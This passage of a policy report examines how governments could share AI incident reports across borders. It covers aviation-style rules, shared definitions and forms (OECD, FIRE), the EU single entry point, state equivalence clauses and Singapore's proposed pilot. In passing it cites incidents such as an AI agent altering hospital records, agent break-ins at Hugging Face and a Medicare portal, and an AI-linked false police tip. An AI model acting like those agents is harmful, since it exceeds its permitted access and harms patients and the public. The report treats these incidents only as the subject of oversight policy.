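Chernobyl had also given governments a common interest, because radiation crossed borders whether or not they trusted each other. The AI incidents of 2026 crossed borders too, but their known effects were far smaller. China and the United States both take part in the medical device exchange, which suggests that rivals can cooperate without a disaster of Chernobyl's size. Their membership does not show that they send each other confidential reports, which depends on whether the two regulators have a confidentiality arrangement.

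### How an aviation-style system would handle an AI incident

Annex 13 fits some AI incidents well. In the earlier example, a Californian developer's agent runs in an Irish data centre for a Japanese customer and alters records at an Australian hospital. Australia would lead the investigation as the country where the event occurred. The United States, as the country of design, and Japan, as roughly the country of the operator, could send representatives. Annex 13 also requires a country to provide relevant information if an aircraft used its facilities or services before the accident, which would cover Ireland.

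The rule for events that the affected country has not noticed would be especially useful. Under it, the United States would have had to notify Australia in the Medicare case, because OpenAI both designed the model and ran the agent. But the US government would have needed to know about the breach, and no US law clearly required OpenAI to report it. Even if California had received a report, state officials would have had to pass it to the federal government before it could go to Australia.

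Other industries build national reporting systems before sharing reports across borders. Wei and Heim note that the IAEA generally requires a country to have its own incident reporting system before it can join the international one for nuclear plants. National authorities then filter the reports and send on only those with lessons for others. In pesticide safety, reports likewise move up through connected systems at five levels. An AI agreement could begin with a similar condition, requiring each country that hosts a frontier developer to mandate reports of break-ins abroad and name one office to pass them on.

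## Can one report serve several governments?

As of early December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor the US state laws let a developer replace a required report with one made to a foreign government. If the invented Belgian hospital incident happened in 2027, the developer would owe reports under four laws to five recipients: the AI Office, one office each in California and New York, and two in Illinois.

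Governments could reduce this work by agreeing on definitions, using the same form, opening one point of entry, or accepting a report made to another authority (equivalence).

| Degree of harmonisation | What the developer saves | What governments give up | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Deciding separately under each law whether the event qualifies | Their own wording of what counts | New York's adoption of California's definitions |
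| Shared form | Writing several versions of the same facts | Some of their own questions | The OECD's form for AI, and FIRE for finance |
| One point of entry | Finding and using several channels | Control over how reports first reach them | The EU's proposal for cybersecurity and data breaches |
| Equivalence | Following a separate set of reporting rules | The right to insist on their own deadline and threshold | Clauses in California's and New York's laws |

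In the Belgian case, a shared form would let the developer write one report, but it would still have to send it to five places. With one point of entry, it would send the report once, but it would still have to check four legal tests and meet the earliest deadline. Only equivalence would reduce how many sets of rules it has to follow.

### Shared definitions

A government can lose some of its law's coverage by adopting another's definitions, as New York did with California's. New York's original RAISE Act covered "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended act uses California's "catastrophic risk", which lowers the casualty threshold to more than 50 people, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. But it no longer covers models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains one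 model on the output of another.

A developer can now use one legal analysis for California and New York, although their deadlines still differ. The definitions could diverge again in practice. Cooley notes that New York's regulator has broad power to make rules and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", while California's has no similar power.

Agreement between the EU and the United States would be harder. The EU counts infringements of fundamental rights as serious incidents, and the US state laws have no such category. The EU would have to drop the category, or the states would have to start collecting reports about, for example, a hiring program that discriminates. The OECD's definitions do not force this choice because they are not binding.

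### The OECD's form

The OECD's common reporting framework of February 2025, by Perset and colleagues, has 29 criteria. Seven are mandatory and cover basics such as a description of the event. The others include details of the harm, the economic setting, the data, the model and its task. A hospital or journalist who knows little about the model can therefore still complete a report, but two reports on the same event may share little beyond the basics.

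The framework is voluntary, and none of the AI laws in the EU or the three US states requires developers to use it. The OECD also runs a monitor that collects AI incidents, mostly from news coverage. The European Commission wants its reporting to align with both the monitor and the framework, which would make reports easier to compare, but developers would still have to use the Commission's template. In its 2025 consultation, the Commission asked companies how the AI Act's reporting duty would interact with other reporting duties.

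A shared form would also need to allow for national differences. California requires reports to explain why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident under its law, which is irrelevant to an official in Brussels. Governments could agree on a common first part for the facts, and each country could add a short annex with its own legal questions. The first part would need a field for where the developer is based, which the OECD's form lacks.

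### FIRE and the financial sector

Financial regulators have gone further with a shared form. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies, published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) in April 2025. FIRE covers operational incidents, including cyberattacks, and allows for initial, intermediate and final reports. It has about 100 fields, roughly half of them optional. A bank's software can use the machine-readable version to fill in several regulators' reports from one set of data.

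Suppose a bank's AI agent freezes 10,000 customers' accounts by mistake. The bank could describe this in FIRE as an operational failure without deciding whether it was an "AI incident". The FSB also meant the format to suit firms that supply banks, so a model's developer could use it.

Each regulator decides whether to adopt FIRE. British regulators took it into account when they proposed new incident reporting rules in December 2024. Banks in the EU must use the templates of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, and cannot send a FIRE report instead, even though the formats are similar. A shared format saves firms the most work when regulators replace their own forms with it, but a regulator that has just introduced a form has little reason to replace it.

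### Why the Hiroshima framework does not report incidents

The OECD developed the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework at the request of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, so that companies could describe how they follow a voluntary code of conduct. It is not a system for reporting incidents. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) explains that the framework groups the code's 11 actions into seven themes, one of which covers "organisational governance and incident management".

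Under that theme, a company would describe how it generally handles incidents. Anthropic, for instance, could explain how it reviews test logs and who decides whether to notify an agency. It would not have to mention the false tip to the Philadelphia police. A company can submit its account at any time, so an incident does not trigger a deadline.

The OECD launched version 2.0 in late May 2026. It is simpler for small firms and makes companies easier to compare by combining tick-box answers with written explanations. Companies submitted 31 reports between June and September, compared with 25 published in all of 2025. Rendtorff-Smith and colleagues write that reports submitted by 15 January 2027 will inform a further OECD analysis.

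The framework can still save developers some work. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) cites a study by the French safety group CeSIA, which compared the framework's questions with the AI Act and its Code of Practice. The study found that 80% of the questions concern matters the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those, or about 46% of all the questions, align strongly or partially with the rules. A signatory of the Code could reuse much of its evidence for these answers. But the overlap concerns risk management, so a company that has completed a Hiroshima report must still notify the AI Office separately of any serious incident.

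### The EU's single entry point

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for several kinds of incident report as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run it. An organisation would submit its information once, and the system would pass it to each authority entitled to receive it.

The proposal covers reports under five EU laws, including those on cybersecurity, personal data and finance. In the Belgian case, it would help the hospital more than the developer. If the agent had also copied patient records, the hospital might have to report to both a cybersecurity authority and a privacy regulator, and it could send both reports through the same system. The proposal does not cover the AI Act, so the developer would still report separately to the AI Office.

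The authorities would keep their own powers and most of their own tests, though the Commission proposed relaxing the one for breaches of personal data. Organisations would have to report only breaches likely to put people at high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The higher threshold would reduce the number of reports, whereas the entry point alone would only change how organisations submit them.

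At the end of 2025, the proposal still needed approval from the European Parliament and the EU's member states. The AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026, came from the same package but is a separate law and did not create the entry point. Companies should check how far the wider proposal has progressed.

A single entry point also collects reports of many organisations' weaknesses in one place. An intruder could learn which hospitals and banks had unrepaired flaws. A system that served several continents would be an even more attractive target, and governments would have to agree on who runs it. They could reduce the security risk by having the system delete its copy of each report after forwarding it.

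### Equivalence in California and New York

California and New York have equivalence clauses, but only for US federal rules. The text of SB 53 in Counsel Stack sets out California's procedure:

1. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document.
2. A developer that wants to follow the federal document instead of California's reporting rules declares this to the office.
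3. California then treats the developer as complying with its reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standards.
4. The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designation.

The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. If it stops meeting these conditions, the office has to revoke the designation.

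The statute does not define "substantially equivalent". A federal rule with the same list of incidents and a 72-hour deadline would clearly be stricter. A rule with a 20-day deadline and a longer list would be harder to judge, because it would be slower but cover more incidents. The office would also have to consider the 24-hour duty to report imminent danger, which is in the same section. A developer following a federal rule that requires no urgent notice might therefore no longer owe one to California.

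Choosing a stricter federal rule is risky for a developer. If the rule allows 72 hours and the developer reports on the tenth day, it would break California law by missing the federal deadline it chose, even though it would have met California's ordinary 15-day deadline. A developer would therefore gain little from the clause unless it had to follow the federal rule anyway.

California also gives up more access to information than New York. Under SB 53, the federal document does not have to require any report to California, and the developer does not have to send the state a copy of its federal reports. In New York, the developer must send copies to the state regulator when it files the federal reports, so the state gets the same information and the developer doesn't have to fill in a second form.

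California publishes a yearly summary of incidents that its Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. If developers reported only to a federal agency and that agency did not pass the reports on, the summary could be empty even in a year with several incidents.

Neither state appears to have designated a federal rule by early December 2026, and there is no obvious candidate. The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October are general advice. CIRCIA, the federal law on reporting cyberattacks, puts the duty to report on the victim. The process that the White House task force has assigned to Emil Michael might eventually produce a suitable document, but the document would have to define the reportable events and set a deadline.

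### What would an EU–US clause need?

A similar clause between the EU and the United States would need new legislation on both sides. The state clauses allow the designation of federal rules only, so California could not designate the EU's Code of Practice even if it thought the Code was stricter. Article 55 requires providers to report to the AI Office, with no exception for those that have already reported to another government. The AI Office could accept a copy of a US report, but the provider would still have to submit it to the AI Office.

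The states cover some minor injuries that the EU might not, and the EU covers infringements of fundamental rights, so neither side's rules are stricter in every respect. Lawmakers could solve this by letting one report satisfy both sides only for events that both cover, such as a death caused by a model that its developer no longer controls. Developers would then save work on the most serious incidents, and each government would keep its own rules for the rest.

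The clause would also have to provide for giving the other governments copies of the report, under the confidentiality arrangements that the AI Act requires for sharing outside the EU. Without copies, a government would have to trust a foreign agency to tell it about harm to its own residents. New York's model is better than California's for this purpose.

Enforcement would also be awkward. If California copied its present clause, its attorney general might have to prove in a state court that a developer had missed an EU deadline, while EU institutions decided how to interpret the deadline. The US Constitution also requires states to get the consent of Congress for some agreements with foreign governments. A state could probably avoid this requirement by accepting EU reports on its own initiative, without a formal agreement. A federal reporting law would give the EU one partner instead of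 three, but Congress has not passed such a law.

### Singapore's proposal of 28 October

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has proposed a smaller step, an international pilot for sharing information on AI incidents. He made the proposal on 28 October 2026 at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Finland and Norway. The meeting involved the European Commission and 22 countries, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

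Interested countries would begin by agreeing on incident categories and what information to share. They would then look for a secure way to collect and exchange reports, and test it before considering anything wider. Wong wanted small groups of countries from different regions to lead the work and build on existing efforts.

The pilot would be voluntary and would cover failures and near misses that existing laws do not require anyone to report. Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses also encounter failures when using the models. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) adds that he wanted the exchange to respect security and commercial secrets.

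Reports from users would reveal problems that regulators might otherwise miss. If hospitals in three countries each noticed that the same model sometimes gave dangerous doses, each might think its own case not worth reporting, but together the cases would show a pattern. User reports would have helped less with break-ins that the victims had not noticed, such as the one at the Medicare portal.

Finland and Norway responded with a joint statement that experts from interested countries would continue the discussion. According to EconoTimes, they gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot. By early December, there was no public sign that the pilot had started.

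#### Support before and after the proposal

Wong's idea had some support before he announced it. In September, the leaders of about 20 countries and the European Commission called for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A few days later, Singapore's senior minister of state Tan Kiat How said countries could agree on incident reporting despite their different approaches to regulation (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). At a closed meeting beside a conference in Singapore in mid-October, countries pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to report AI cyberattacks faster, according to *Singapore International Cyber Week* (Ng, 2026).

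The most relevant step since then is the 9 November *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Its signatories see value in aligning how they classify incidents and in sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, losses of control and warning signs of serious harm. The wording could include near misses. But the declaration commits them to little in practice. They recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" and set no date for deciding.

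The Dutch government lists nine countries as signatories to the declaration, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom but not Singapore. OpenAI and Hugging Face, the developer and the victim in the year's best-known break-in, both signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

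The absences matter for reporting because most frontier developers are in the United States or China. The signatories can share what they learn from their own agencies and from cooperating companies, but they cannot require the American or Chinese government to pass on a report.

Other meetings in November added little on incidents. On 12 November, the United Kingdom and Norway promised to promote "more complementary and interoperable" AI governance. Their statement, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), creates no legal obligations and does not mention incident reports. The UN held a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November. Finland's minister said it had heeded the September call, but the main message her ministry reported was about human-centred development and sharing AI's benefits (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit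 on AI Safety*).

### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, could test common categories. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its founding members included the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan and Singapore.

The network works on testing models and does not appear to run an exchange of incident reports. Its members have run joint tests, for example of AI agents and of models in several languages, to find out why laboratories get different results. The Paris Declaration gives the network a role in making evaluations comparable, but the part on incident reporting does not mention the network.

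Its members would still be useful to one. They understand the models and have practice agreeing on what a test result means. The US institute's membership would also bring in a government that did not sign the Paris Declaration. But few institutes can demand a developer's logs, and the institutes may not be open at weekends. They would be better suited to comparing incidents afterwards than to passing on an urgent warning.

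### A voluntary pilot or binding rules?

A voluntary pilot could start within months, because no parliament would have to pass a law. It could include near misses, and governments could change categories that did not work. A binding agreement would take much longer, and governments might commit to the wrong categories before trying them on real reports.

A voluntary system is weak because the least cooperative companies and countries can stay out. A developer that hides a break-in from its own government will not volunteer it to a foreign one. Binding laws can penalise failure to report, but they do not guarantee a report either. GovAI infers from how the 2026 incidents became public that existing mandatory reporting regimes have important gaps.

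Governments can do both. National laws could require developers to report, and the pilot could let governments exchange what they learn from the reports. Limits on onward sharing, such as California's, would restrict this exchange at first, so the pilot would probably have to begin with incidents that governments found in their own use of AI or that developers had already published.

There is also a case for keeping the regimes different. Nobody knows yet whether 72 hours is better than 15 days, or whether reports should go to an emergency office or a financial regulator. If every government adopted the same rule now, they might all make the same mistake. With different rules, they could compare results and copy the rules that work best. New York has already adopted much of California's wording while keeping its own 72-hour deadline.

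This argument is weaker for differences in deadlines. The same few developers have to follow all the laws, and a cautious one will write its report for the earliest deadline. California would then receive its copy early too, so nobody would learn how developers behave when they have 15 days. Differences in who receives a report, or in how well the recipient protects it, are easier to study because each agency handles its copy separately.

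Incident totals can't be compared reliably if governments count incidents differently. Shared categories and a common form would make experiments with different reporting rules more useful, and governments could adopt both while keeping their own deadlines and penalties.

The countries interested in Singapore's proposal could try this without waiting for new incidents. Each could classify the same published cases from 2026, such as the Hugging Face break-in, the visa applications and the false police tip, and fill in the same form. If their officials disagreed about how serious the police tip was, or whether the 20 visa applications were one incident or 20, they would know which definitions to settle before the next report arrived.
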